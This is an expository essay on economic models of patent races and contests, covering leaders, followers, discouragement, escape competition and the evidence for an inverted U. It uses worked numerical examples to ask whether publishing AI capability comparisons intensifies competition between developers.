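# Observable progress and effort in patent races and contests, and what they imply for publishing AI capability comparisons

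## What is a race model, and what can rivals observe?

A patent race is a competition in which several firms try to make the same invention and the first to succeed takes the patent, leaving the others with little or nothing. Economists began to model such races in the late 1970s, mainly to find out whether an industry with many competitors does more research than one with few. The same tools apply to athletes in a final, states building missiles and companies training AI systems. In each case, we can ask how hard each rival works and whether that changes when it can see how far the others have got. This matters in practice for AI because forecasters and evaluators publish comparisons of who is ahead, and the competitors read them.

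A contest is any competition in which rivals spend effort to raise their chance of winning a prize. A race is a contest in which the first to complete a task wins most or all of the prize, as when two laboratories look for the same drug molecule. A tournament is a contest that runs to a deadline, when someone ranks what each contestant has produced, as when programmers submit entries by a closing date.

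Effort is what a rival chooses to put into the race, such as research spending or hours of work. Progress is how far that rival has got. The gap is the leader's progress minus the follower's, and rivals are neck-and-neck when the gap is zero or close to it. Effort usually produces progress, but the result depends partly on luck and can take time, so a hard-working rival can still be behind.

### One breakthrough and nothing before it

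The early models are based on the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. A laboratory with a hazard rate of 0.5 per year has roughly a 1% chance of making its discovery in the coming week. If the rate never changes, the average wait is two years.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, supposed that identical firms each pay a sum at the start for a random completion date, and that a larger payment buys a higher hazard rate. The firm with the earliest date wins. Because the dates are drawn independently, the hazard rates add up, and a firm with hazard rate h that faces rivals with a combined rate of a will eventually win with probability h/(h + a). Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply with the same main title, kept nearly all of this but had each firm pay a fixed entry fee and then keep paying until somebody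 wins.

Solving such a model means finding its Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no firm could do better by changing only its own plan. For example, suppose each firm's hazard rate equals its effort x, and effort costs x²/2 per year until the race ends. The winner gets a prize worth 1, the loser gets nothing, there is no entry fee, and the discount rate is 0.1 per year.

Take a lone firm, and write V for the value of still being in the race with the prize unclaimed. A year's return on that value, 0.1V, has to equal what the firm expects to gain per year. It has a chance x of swapping V for the prize, and it pays its running cost:

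0.1V = x(1 − V) − x²/2

The firm picks the x that maximizes the right-hand side. Setting the derivative to zero gives the first-order condition, x = 1 − V. The firm adds effort until the last unit costs as much as the firm would gain by winning now instead of carrying on. Substituting V = 1 − x gives x² + 0.2x − 0.2 = 0, so x is about 0.36 and V is about 0.64.

Now add an identical rival with effort y. The rival may win at any moment, in which case the firm loses V:

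0.1V = x(1 − V) − yV − x²/2

The first-order condition is still x = 1 − V. The firms are identical, so y = x, and the equation becomes 1.5x² − 0.9x − 0.1 = 0. Each firm now chooses about 0.70, nearly twice the effort of the lone firm, and V drops to about 0.30. The rival makes waiting less valuable, so each firm gains more by winning today. The rival's hazard rate enters the firm's problem exactly as a higher discount rate would.

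A consolation prize lowers effort. If the loser received 0.5, each firm would choose an effort of only about 0.42. Reinganum (1982) proved in *A Dynamic Game of R and D* that raising the reward for imitators also lowers every firm's effort at all times before the final date.

Loury and Lee and Wilde disagree about what happens as more firms join, and the example reproduces the disagreement. The table gives each firm's effort and the average wait, in years, until somebody makes the discovery. In the right-hand columns the firm chooses x once and pays x²/2 once, at the start. (A yearly bill and a single bill are different amounts of money, so the comparison to make is down each column, not across.)

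| Firms | Effort of each, paying as the race runs | Average wait | Effort of each, paying at the start | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Lee and Wilde found that each firm works harder as the field grows if firms pay for research as they go, while Loury found that each works less, from two firms upwards, if they pay in advance. *R & D Investment in Strategic Settings* (Castañeda Sabido, 1994), a survey of these models, traced the reversal entirely to the cost assumption. An extra rival lowers expected profit in both cases, but a firm that pays as it goes also expects to stop paying sooner. Castañeda Sabido suggested using the advance-payment version for research that consists mostly of building laboratories and buying equipment. An AI developer pays for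 data centres in advance and for salaries and electricity as it goes, so it is not obvious which assumption fits better.

Rivalry also lowers the racers' combined payoff. In the pay-as-you-go example, a single owner of both laboratories would run each at about 0.27, and the pair would be worth 0.73 to that owner, compared with 0.61 for the two rivals together. Each rival ignores that part of the increase in its own chance of winning comes from reducing the other's. Loury also concluded that, for a given number of firms, each invests more than is socially optimal, at least where the prize equals the invention's value to society. Castañeda Sabido reported the opposite for the pay-in-advance model, but the algebra supports Loury's conclusion. With the numbers used here, a joint owner paying in advance would choose about 0.26 per laboratory, while rivals would choose 0.50.

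### When there is no progress to see

No firm in this example is ever ahead. A firm that has searched for five years without success has the same chance of succeeding next month as one that started this morning, provided they work equally hard. This property is called memorylessness, and it comes with the exponential distribution that all these models use for completion dates. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, denies that such a game is a race, because no firm can pull ahead. It is a race under the definition above, but the objection is fair, and it limits what we can learn from the early models about published comparisons.

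Reinganum's model shows the limit most clearly. She let firms vary their effort over time, up to a final date at which they give up, and let each firm's plan depend on how much knowledge every firm had accumulated. In equilibrium, however, effort depends only on the date and rises as the final date approaches. Reinganum assumed that research findings stay private, but in this equilibrium a firm would not change its effort even if it could see its rival's findings. She also warned that the result "will not generalize to alternative distribution functions", and later work confirmed this.

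*An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) uses a more general hazard rate, λu + γz^ψ, where u is current effort, z is the stock of knowledge from past effort, λ and γ are their weights, and ψ sets how quickly the hazard rate rises as knowledge accumulates. If γ = 0, past effort has no effect, and if λ = 1, the cost is quadratic and the loser gets nothing, the equation for V also reduces to the one in the worked example. If γ is above zero, a firm can be ahead because it has accumulated more knowledge. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) instead lets a firm pull ahead by splitting the project into two stages.

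When one firm can be ahead of another, it matters what kind of plan each follows. A firm could fix a spending schedule on the first day and stick to it without observing its rival. Or it could follow a rule that assigns an effort to every possible state of the race, such as "0.8 if level, 0.3 if two steps behind". The state is whatever still affects the outcome, normally each rival's progress, regardless of how they got there. If the firms' rules are best replies to one another from every state, including states that nobody expects to reach, they form a Markov perfect equilibrium. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) solves a patent race for such an equilibrium, and Doraszelski used the same idea under the name "feedback strategies".

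A firm can follow a state-dependent strategy only if it can see the state of the race, so models with such strategies usually assume that each rival knows how far the other has got. That is a strong assumption about laboratories that keep secrets. Researchers who relax it study disclosure policies, which are rules for what contestants learn about one another and when.

### Four things a rival might see

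When people ask whether AI rivals can "see each other," they may mean seeing a rival's effort, progress, capability, or decision to slow down. In the worked example, the answer is different for each.

Effort is the input, such as money, staff or computing power. If a firm in the example learnt that its rival had fixed its effort at 0.36, its best reply would be 0.60. If the rival had fixed its effort at 1.0, the best reply would be 0.75. At the equilibrium of 0.70, each firm has guessed the other's effort correctly and gains nothing by observing it, but observing effort matters when the guesses may be wrong.

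The example doesn't include progress, so news of it would change nothing there. In richer models progress matters a great deal, and rivals can sometimes see it when they can't see effort. Fudenberg and colleagues analysed firms that cannot monitor a rival's current research and see its progress only after a lag. During the lag, a follower can overtake the leader before the leader has time to respond. Effort can also take a long time to produce progress. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) modelled research whose results arrive long after the investment, and gave the example of the New Horizons probe, which left Earth in 2006 and passed Pluto in 2015. An observer in 2010 would have badly misjudged the effort behind the project by looking only at its results.

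Capability is what a rival can do now, regardless of how hard it is working or how far it still has to go. The closest term in Doraszelski's formula is λ, the yield of a unit of current effort, although he gave both firms the same λ. If one firm in the example has a λ of 2 and both firms know it, the weaker firm raises its effort from 0.70 to about 0.83. This result depends on there being no gap by which a firm can fall behind. A benchmark score for an AI system measures capability. It measures progress in a race only if the finish line is on the same scale, and there is no agreement on where the finish line for AI would be, or whether there is one.

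A developer might slow down for the sake of pacing, which means deliberately working below full speed so that safety work can keep up. If one firm in the example stopped for good, the other would fall back to the lone firm's 0.36 if it saw this happen, but would otherwise continue at 0.70 even though its competitor had left. A company that releases nothing for a year may be pacing itself, may have become discouraged, or may be training something large in private, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

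### Four results that are easy to confuse

The claim that publishing comparisons intensifies the race could be about one rival's effort, total effort, the speed of discovery or safety, and some of these can rise while others fall.

In the table's pay-in-advance columns, each firm's effort falls from 0.50 to 0.42 as the number of firms rises from two to four, while total effort rises from about 1.0 to 1.7. An observer who interviewed only one firm would wrongly report that competition had weakened.

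In the example, total effort determines speed, because the hazard rate of the first discovery is the sum of the efforts. In a race with several steps, speed also depends on how that effort is divided between the firms. Suppose the leader needs one more breakthrough and the follower needs two, and each breakthrough arrives at a hazard rate equal to the effort behind it. If the leader works at 0.7 and the follower at 0.3 throughout, the average wait is 1.3 years. If the two efforts are swapped, the total is still 1.0, but the average wait grows to 1.7 years because the firm that needs more breakthroughs is doing more of the work. So news that discourages the follower and spurs the leader by the same amount would bring the discovery forward without changing total effort.

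These equations leave out safety. The winner collects a prize of 1 however it got there, and an early discovery is worth more than a late one. That may be a reasonable simplification for a new drug, but a model of a technology that can cause a disaster if its developers hurry also needs to include a choice between speed and precaution and specify who bears the loss when things go wrong. In such a model, total effort could rise because rivals are taking fewer precautions to get ahead or because they are all spending more on testing, and an observer who saw only the total could not tell which.

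## Who works harder, the leader or the follower?

In the first models that allow one firm to get ahead of another, the follower usually stops working altogether. In later models, the follower stays in the race. In most of these, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work hardest when they are level.

### Quitting at the slightest lead

Suppose a laboratory's hazard rate rises with its experience, and it gains exactly one year of experience for each year it stays open. Two such laboratories compete for a patent that would cover the costs of one but not both, and one opened a day before the other. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that the later laboratory drops out immediately, however short the head start. They called this ε-preemption because ε stands for an arbitrarily small quantity.

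The proof works backwards in time. A laboratory that loses money at first will eventually have enough experience to expect a profit even against an active rival. The leader reaches that point a day before the follower does. From then on the leader will never leave, so the follower, which still expects a loss, should. Because both can foresee this, the leader has no reason to give up just before that date and the follower has no reason to keep spending until then. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date back to the start. The follower quits because it can never become the favourite, even though discovery is partly luck and its chance of winning may be almost as good as the leader's.

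Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival, and that the rival affects the winner's behavior only in the first stage, if at all. Who wins in their model depends on the starting distance, but also on how much each firm values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future and how efficiently it makes progress.

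### Why a follower might stay

A follower that can overtake has a reason to continue. Fudenberg and colleagues called overtaking "leapfrogging" and described two ways it can happen.

One way to give the follower a chance is to split the project into steps. If the project requires a preliminary invention, the less experienced firm may get lucky and make it first, and its rival may then quit. Depending on costs, the follower in this model gives up at the start, stays until a cut-off date, or carries on unless the leader completes the first step early.

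The other is delayed observation. Suppose the prize is worth 10, and in each period a firm can take one step at a cost of 1, sprint two steps at a cost of 3, or quit. Neither firm sees the other's choice until the period is over. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles an exact tie. Suppose also that the leader needs one step and the follower two. A single step doesn't guarantee the leader a win, because the follower can tie by sprinting. In equilibrium both randomize. The leader sprints with probability 0.4 and otherwise takes one step, while the follower sprints with probability 0.4 and otherwise quits. If the follower needed three steps, it would quit for certain. If the two were level, both would sprint.

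When Fudenberg and colleagues halved the delay, the largest gap at which a follower still competes also halved, and as the delay approached zero the model returned to ε-preemption. Faster news about progress therefore reduces competition in this model, because a follower whose progress is visible can't surprise the leader. The result is probably too stark for real research, where progress is uncertain, and Fudenberg and colleagues did not insist that a tiny disadvantage always makes a follower's position worthless.

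A follower can also gamble. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models two firms that pay the same running cost and choose between steady work, which adds one unit of progress a year, and risky work, whose results vary at random. Only the leader can make the final breakthrough. A follower that works steadily never catches up, so it chooses risky work however poor the average return. It quits once the gap reaches a threshold.

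Suppose the prize is 1, the running cost is 0.1 a year, the leader's hazard rate is 0.5, the discount rate is 0.1, and risky work is as productive on average as steady work. If a year of risky work has a standard deviation of one unit, the threshold under Liu's equations is about 1.5 years of steady work. With a tenth of that standard deviation, it is about eight weeks, and with none, the result is ε-preemption again. If risky work is somewhat more productive on average than steady work, a leader whose rival is close to quitting will choose it too, to push the rival out.

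*Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987) found that followers are more inclined than leaders to choose a risky line of research. An observer who tracked only spending would miss this choice.

### A race in two steps

Grossman and Shapiro let firms vary their effort freely in a race with two equally difficult steps, which we can think of as research and development. Breakthroughs come at random times, and each firm learns immediately when the other completes a step. We use the same numbers as in the one-breakthrough example: the hazard rate of a firm's next step equals its effort x, effort costs x²/2 per year, the prize is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1.

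Write V for the value of a firm's present position, V⁺ for its value after the firm's own next step, and V⁻ for its value after the rival's next step. If the rival's effort is y, then

0.1V = x(V⁺ − V) + y(V⁻ − V) − x²/2

As before, the firm picks the x that maximizes the right-hand side, which gives x = V⁺ − V. Effort equals the gain in value from the next step. (With a different cost function, it is the marginal cost of effort that equals this gain.)

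We solve the race from the end. When both firms have one step left, they are in the one-breakthrough race, where each chooses 0.70 and has a position worth 0.30. A follower that catches up therefore has a position worth 0.30. We use that value to solve the state in which one firm is ahead, and then the start.

| Position | Value now | Value after own next step | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, two steps left each | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
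| Leader, one step left against two | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Follower, two steps left against one | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Level, one step left each | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The gain is largest in the last row because the next step wins the whole prize, and until a firm takes that step it could lose everything at any moment. The leader in the second row is also one step from the whole prize, but it has less to gain because its position is already worth 0.53. The follower has little to lose, but a successful step only takes it into a contest that requires heavy effort and is worth 0.30.

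Grossman and Shapiro proved that this ordering holds whatever the numbers, as long as each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. A leader works harder than an active follower, and both work harder still if the follower catches up. Two level firms also work harder when both have finished the first step than when neither has.

Grossman and Shapiro could not prove what happens to the leader's effort when one firm first gets ahead, because two effects oppose each other. The leader is closer to the prize, which raises its effort. In the example, a lone firm would raise its effort from 0.27 to 0.36 on completing the first step. But the follower has also slowed down, which makes waiting less dangerous for the leader and so lowers its effort. This second effect is small in the example. If the follower had continued at 0.35, the leader would have chosen 0.49 instead of 0.47. In most of the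 simulations in which the follower stayed in the race, the leader sped up. The follower never sped up, although Grossman and Shapiro constructed a special case in which it would.

### Where the discouraged effort goes

Economists call the follower's fall in effort the discouragement effect. Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, traced it to the spending that later battles would require. The clearest case is a series of battles in which the higher spender always wins and neither side recovers what it spends. Suppose the first to win two battles takes the prize. If each side has won one, they spend so much on the last battle that neither expects a net gain from it. A side that is one battle behind therefore gains nothing by drawing level, so it spends nothing. Because the loser of the first battle will give up, that battle effectively decides the whole prize, and both sides spend on it as if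 it were the last.

In the two-step race, when one firm takes the lead, the follower cuts its effort but the leader raises its own by slightly more, so total effort edges up from 0.70 to 0.72. If the follower then catches up, the total almost doubles, to 1.39. So a visible lead may shift effort from the follower to the leader without reducing the total.

The move also makes the discovery come sooner. With one firm a step ahead, the average remaining wait is 1.6 years, compared with 1.8 years if both firms had continued at 0.35 until the leader won or the follower caught up.

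The combined total is nearly constant partly because of the particular numbers chosen. The table below gives both firms' combined effort in each state for other discount rates, and for the case where a firm must pay a fixed cost each year to stay active.

| Discount rate | Fixed cost per year | Start | One firm ahead | Level, one step left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 1.33 |
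| 0.5 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 1.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.44 | not reached |

Patient firms reduce their total effort when a lead opens, and impatient ones increase it. A small increase in fixed cost can make the follower quit. Grossman and Shapiro showed that a follower quits if catching up is worth less than the lowest average cost of progress, meaning the cost per unit of hazard rate. With a fixed cost of 0.03, that lowest average cost is 0.24 and catching up is worth 0.28, so the follower stays. With a fixed cost of 0.04, the lowest average cost is 0.28 and catching up is worth 0.27, so it quits. Total effort then halves as soon as one firm gets ahead, and the firms work harder at the start because the first step now decides the race, as in Konrad's battles. To predict how a follower would respond to bad news, a forecaster would need to know its fixed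 costs, which outsiders often can't see.

Effort also depends on the rules of the contest. Konrad also considered lottery battles, in which a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. When one side needs one more victory to take the prize and the other needs two, winning the next battle is worth 3/4 of the prize to the leader and 1/4 to the follower. The standard lottery formulas then give total spending, as a fraction of the prize, of 0.33 in the opening battle, 0.19 when one side is ahead and 0.50 in a deciding battle. Total spending therefore falls by more than 40% from the opening battle when one side takes the lead. A lottery battle takes place on schedule however little anyone spends, so effort affects only who wins. In Grossman and Shapiro's race, effort also affects how soon someone wins, so the leader has a reason to hurry even when its rival has slackened.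 Research seems closer to this race, but a fixed deadline, such as a procurement decision, would make it more like the lottery.

None of this directly compares a race where rivals can see each other's progress with one where they can't. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, firms always see each other's steps, and the totals describe what happens as the race develops. Grossman and Shapiro thought a delay in observing the rival would be realistic, but left it out because each firm would have to keep revising its beliefs.

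The doubling of effort also comes from the follower taking the step, not from hearing that the leader has. If the leader handed over its result, the follower would draw level at once. In the example, this would leave the leader 0.23 worse off and the follower 0.25 better off, so both would agree to a licence at some price, even though it would start the most intense phase of the race. Publishing a method can therefore intensify a race by letting the follower catch up, which publishing a ranking does not do.

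### The gap and the distance to the finish

When the follower caught up, the gap closed and the two had fewer steps left in total. Either change could have raised their effort.

In the main model of Harris and Vickers (1987), *Racing with Uncertainty*, a single number describes the state of the race, as in a tug-of-war, and the first to pull far enough ahead wins. The leader makes the greater effort, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. Cao (2014), *Racing under uncertainty*, found a similar discouragement effect for a wider class of cost functions. But in a tug-of-war, a larger lead is also a shorter distance to victory, so the model can't separate the effects of the two. Harris and Vickers also analysed a race with two dimensions, where they obtained the same results only under certain conditions.

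We can separate them by adding a third step to the worked example. Each entry in the table is a firm's effort, where the row gives the number of steps the firm has left and the column gives the number its rival has left.

| Own steps left | Rival has 3 left | Rival has 2 left | Rival has 1 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

In every row the largest entry is the one where the rival is level, so a firm at a given distance from its own finish works hardest when the two are tied. When the firms have four steps left in total, their combined effort is 0.70 if each has two left. It is 0.42 if one has a single step left and the other has three, and the follower then contributes almost nothing. A two-step lead therefore lowers total effort, while a one-step lead leaves it roughly unchanged.

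Nearness to the finish has an effect of about the same size. Firms that stay level the whole way raise their effort from 0.22 each to 0.35 and then 0.70 as they advance. If one firm stays one step ahead, their combined effort still rises from 0.47 to 0.72. An observer who saw two AI developers increase their spending together could not conclude that a narrowing gap was the cause, since both might believe they were getting close to something valuable. A published comparison can show developers how far apart they are but not how many steps are left, and without knowing that, even a developer who trusted this model completely could not tell which row of the table applied.

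## Why do firms level with each other innovate to escape competition?

In the races described so far, firms earn nothing until one of them wins, and then the race is over. But most companies sell products while they do research, and an invention puts them ahead for a while without ending the competition. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000) modelled such an industry in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*. Two firms sell similar products, each innovation cuts a firm's production costs by one step, and the gap between the firms determines what each earns. A firm that is behind must catch up before it can take the lead, so economists call this step-by-step innovation.

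A firm deciding whether to innovate compares what it would earn afterwards with what it earns now. Competition may reduce current profit by more, which would strengthen the incentive to innovate. Economists had long suspected that competition discourages research. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1943 that firms need some monopoly profit as a reward for inventing, and competition erodes that profit.

### Ahead, behind and level

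Suppose a leader earns 10 a year and a laggard earns nothing. When the two are level, each earns 4 if they compete weakly and 1 if they undercut each other's prices.

| | Soft competition | Tough competition |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from moving ahead | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Yearly gain from catching up | 4 − 0 = 4 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Tougher competition gives level firms more reason to pull ahead, because it lowers the profits they earn while level. Economists call the resulting extra innovation the escape-competition effect. Tougher competition also gives a laggard less reason to innovate, because catching up would only lead to a price war. This fall in the laggard's incentive is called the Schumpeterian effect.

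To work out how much effort these gains lead to, we can use a simpler version of the model from *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), in which the gap never exceeds one step. If the leader innovates again, the laggard automatically copies the leader's previous technology, so the leader has nothing to gain and does no research. In the single-prize race, by contrast, the leader worked harder than the follower.

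As before, effort is the hazard rate of a firm's next step. Suppose that an effort of x costs 50x² a year, that copying gives the laggard an extra hazard rate of 0.15, and that firms don't discount the future. If x is the effort of a level firm and y that of a laggard, the equilibrium conditions are

50x² + 15x = gain from moving ahead

50y² + (15 + 100x)y = gain from catching up + 50x²

The second equation has 50x² on the right because a laggard that draws level gets a chance to take the lead. The laggard therefore does some research even if level firms earn nothing.

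When the gains change from 6 and 4 to 9 and 1, x rises from 0.23 to 0.30 and y falls from 0.15 to 0.11. Under tough competition, each level firm spends 4.5 a year on research while earning only 1. It accepts the loss because it expects to recover the money when it leads.

### Why the curve bends

Competition also changes how much of the time firms are level. In the example, an industry with soft competition stays level for 2.2 years on average before one firm gets ahead, and the other then takes an average of 3.4 years to catch up. With tough competition, the averages are 1.7 and 3.9 years. Tougher competition therefore reduces the share of time that firms are level, which is when they work hardest. This is called the composition effect.

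The table adds three more cases, from the softest competition the model allows to the toughest. An advance is a step beyond the best existing technology, so it doesn't include catching up.

| Yearly profit of each level firm | Effort of a level firm | Effort of a laggard | Share of time level | Advances per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 44% | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 39% | 1.79 |
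| 2 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 33% | 1.82 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 30% | 1.81 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 28% | 1.80 |

The last column rises and then falls, a shape economists call an inverted U. When competition is soft, industries are level more often, so the extra effort of level firms has more influence on the total. When competition is already tough, one firm is usually behind with less incentive to catch up, and its reduced effort lowers the total.

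The bend is very slight, however. Cutting profit from 4 to 1 makes level firms work about a third harder, but technology advances only 1% faster. This changes little with other numbers. More competition always slows progress if copying is slow enough, and always speeds it up if copying is fast enough. At copying speeds in between, progress follows an inverted U but never falls more than about 9% below its peak.

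The earlier and more general model supports the inverted U even less. Aghion and colleagues let leaders get any number of steps ahead and solved the model numerically. More competition usually raised growth, all the way up to maximum competition. It eventually lowered growth only when each innovation was far too large to match observed growth and research spending.

They also found that a little copying usually raises growth because it brings firms level more often, while a lot of copying reduces growth because a lead no longer lasts. In the simpler model with tough competition, advances per decade rise from 1.57 without copying to 1.98 when the laggard copies at a hazard rate of 0.30, then fall to 1.47 at a rate of 1.

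### Evidence from British firms

Aghion and colleagues (2005) studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. For each industry and year, they calculated the average number of American patents per firm, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited. They measured competition as one minus the average profit margin, after allowing for the cost of capital. A value of 1 means firms have no market power, and 0.95 means an average margin of 5%.

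They found that patenting rose with competition until the competition measure reached about 0.95, near its median, and then fell. This estimate allows for permanent differences between industries and for changes common to all of them. Research spending showed the same pattern, but that sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

Innovation can itself affect profit margins, so Aghion and colleagues used events that changed competition for other reasons: the Thatcher government's privatizations, the European single market programme and the competition authority's interventions in particular industries, such as brewing in 1986. The curve hardly changed when they isolated the effect of competition this way.

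The estimated curve is much steeper than the model's. Its coefficients imply that an industry with an average margin of 13% would produce about 70% fewer patents than the same industry at the peak. But the standard deviation of the competition measure was only 0.02, and moving that far from the peak reduces patents by about 8%. The steep parts of the curve therefore depend heavily on a few industries and years with unusual margins. If those parts are real, the composition effect in the simple model can't fully explain the curve.

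An inverted U also doesn't prove that firms are escaping competition. *Reconciling the Original Schumpeterian Model with the Observed Inverted-U Relationship between Competition and Innovation* (2018) derives the same shape from investors' difficulty in telling talented innovators from untalented imitators. When profits are high, many imitators pose as innovators, which makes it harder for the talented ones to borrow. More competition drives some of the imitators away, which makes borrowing easier.

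Two other tests in the 2005 study address the mechanism more directly. Productivity gaps between firms were wider where competition was tougher, as the composition effect implies. Industries with smaller gaps also patented more at every level of competition, and their curve was steeper. The evidence for the steeper curve is weaker, because the two terms that measure the difference are statistically significant together but not separately.

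### Did later studies find the same curve?

Correa (2012), in *Innovation and competition*, reanalysed the same British data and found that more competition went with more innovation between 1973 and 1982, but that there was no relationship afterwards. Correa linked this change to the creation in 1982 of an American appeals court that hears patent cases. The court could matter for British firms because the study counted their American patents.

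In *Competition and Innovation*, Hashmi (2013) studied listed American manufacturers, using exchange rates to isolate changes in competition, and found that more competition was associated with slightly less innovation. To reconcile the American and British findings, he modified the model and argued that British firms were more nearly level with their rivals than American firms were, which he said the data supported.

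An earlier draft of the paper makes this explanation less convincing. In that draft, Hashmi (2011) used other measures of foreign competition and found that more competition went with more innovation in the United States. He explained that result by assuming that American firms were the more neck-and-neck, and reported some support for this too, though not strong. But the average productivity gap in the draft's data was 0.49 in both countries. Since the model can be made to fit either result after the fact, it is little help in predicting which to expect in a new industry.

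Studies of other countries have also produced mixed results. Peneder and Wörter (2013), in *Competition, R&D and Innovation*, found an inverted U among Swiss firms, measuring competition by the number of competitors. *Innovation and competition in the Netherlands*, from the Dutch statistics office, also found that competition discourages innovation beyond a certain point. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in their survey *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, listed studies from Sweden and Japan that cast doubt on the curve, and a Spanish one that found a positive relationship. They concluded that the inverted U had "held up reasonably well" but that the effect of competition was more often positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper, so this assessment isn't independent.

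Their survey also discusses the growth of Chinese imports, which seems to have increased patenting by European firms and reduced it among American ones. Griffith and Van Reenen suggested that European markets were less competitive beforehand, so Europe was on the rising side of the curve and the United States on the falling side. That is possible, but Hashmi's draft reports much higher profit margins in the United States than in Britain, which would suggest weaker competition and put the United States on the rising side. Britain isn't all of Europe, and the two sets of margins may not be comparable, but the example shows how hard it is to place a country on the curve before seeing how competition affected its patenting.

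Studies of single industries avoid some of these comparisons. Griffith and Van Reenen cited Igami and Uetake (2020), which estimated that innovation in hard disk drives increased as the industry went from one firm to two and then three, with no clear pattern beyond that. They also cited Goettler and Gordon (2011), which estimated that Intel would have innovated about 4% more without its rival AMD. Computer chips last for years, so even a monopolist has to improve them to sell more to existing customers.

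Together, these studies make me fairly confident that more competition often encourages innovation when there is little competition to start with. I am much less confident that innovation falls once competition passes a certain level, and I would put almost no weight on an estimate of that level for an industry nobody has studied.

### Laggards a long way behind

A laggard's response depends partly on how hard it is to catch up. In the main version of the 2000 model, one innovation closes a gap of any size. When innovations are small and competition is less than perfect, a laggard three steps behind therefore works about three times as hard as one a single step behind. Aghion and colleagues also tried a version in which catching up gets harder as the gap grows. In that version, laggards did less research, leaders and level firms did more, and industries were level less often.

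More recent work has paid more attention to discouraged laggards. *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion* (Chen and Ming, 2022) describes a 2009 study by Aghion and others, which found that when foreign firms entered a market, domestic firms close to the best available technology innovated more, while those far from it innovated less. This fits the idea that only firms with a realistic chance of escaping competition will try to.

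Chen and Ming also discussed a model by Liu, Mian and Sufi (2019) in which low interest rates widen the gap between leaders and laggards. Low rates encourage all firms to invest, but leaders respond more strongly because they want to avoid becoming level again. Laggards expect this and are discouraged. Akcigit and Ates (2021) instead attributed widening gaps to knowledge now spreading more slowly from leaders to laggards.

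Chen and Ming studied American manufacturers between 1970 and 2010. When an industry's profits fell sharply, the most research-intensive firms increased their research intensity and the least research-intensive firms reduced theirs. This is only indirect evidence about laggards, because Chen and Ming sorted firms by research intensity, not by how far behind they were.

### What a ranking could change

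In the step-by-step models, every firm already knows how far ahead or behind it is. Level firms work harder because competition keeps their profits low, and two firms in a price war will notice it whether or not anyone publishes a comparison. We therefore can't infer from the escape-competition effect what would happen if firms learnt for the first time that they were level.

A published ranking could still affect these incentives if customers use it. Suppose buyers can't tell which product is better, and a leader earns 6 a year, a laggard 3, and level firms 4 each. Moving ahead is worth 2 a year and catching up is worth 1. Now suppose a trusted ranking sends buyers to the better product, so that the leader earns 10 and the laggard nothing, while level firms still earn 4. Moving ahead is now worth 6 and catching up is worth 4. This ranking raises both gains, whereas tougher price competition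 raised the first and reduced the second. A ranking that only the rivals read would not change these profits.

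## When does falling behind make a rival work harder?

When one rival gets ahead, economists call the pattern "increasing dominance" if the leader tries harder and tends to stay in front, and "action-reaction" if the follower tries harder and the lead tends to change hands. Rasmusen (1989) credits the terms to Vickers (1986) in an unpublished draft, *A Theory of Rivalry*.

Both terms compare the follower's effort with the leader's. Neither describes whether the follower works harder than it did before it fell behind, which matters more to someone deciding whether to publish a comparison. Whether the follower speeds up or slows down, it may still be doing more or less than the leader.

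In Vickers's model, as Rasmusen describes it, two firms bid for each new cost-saving technology, and either can win it. Suppose that if the leader wins the next one, it earns 12 and the follower earns nothing, but if the follower wins, it earns 8 and the old leader earns 3. In a single auction, the leader would bid up to 9, the difference between 12 and 3, and the follower up to 8, so the leader stays ahead. If competition were softer, so that a win by the follower earned it 9 and left the old leader with 5, the leader would bid up to 7 and the follower up to 9, so the follower would win. The follower wins whenever the firms' combined profits would be higher if it took the lead.

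This follower can jump straight into the lead, while the follower in the two-step race must draw level first. Rasmusen showed that in a single-round contest, the chance to jump ahead is enough to remove discouragement. If one success takes a rival from behind to ahead, both rivals have the same amount at stake and work as hard as if they were level.

### A rival's success as good news

The races described so far also assume that everyone knows the project is possible. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) drops this assumption. A rival's success at an intermediate stage then puts the follower behind, but it also suggests that the project can be done. Whether the follower works harder depends on which effect is larger.

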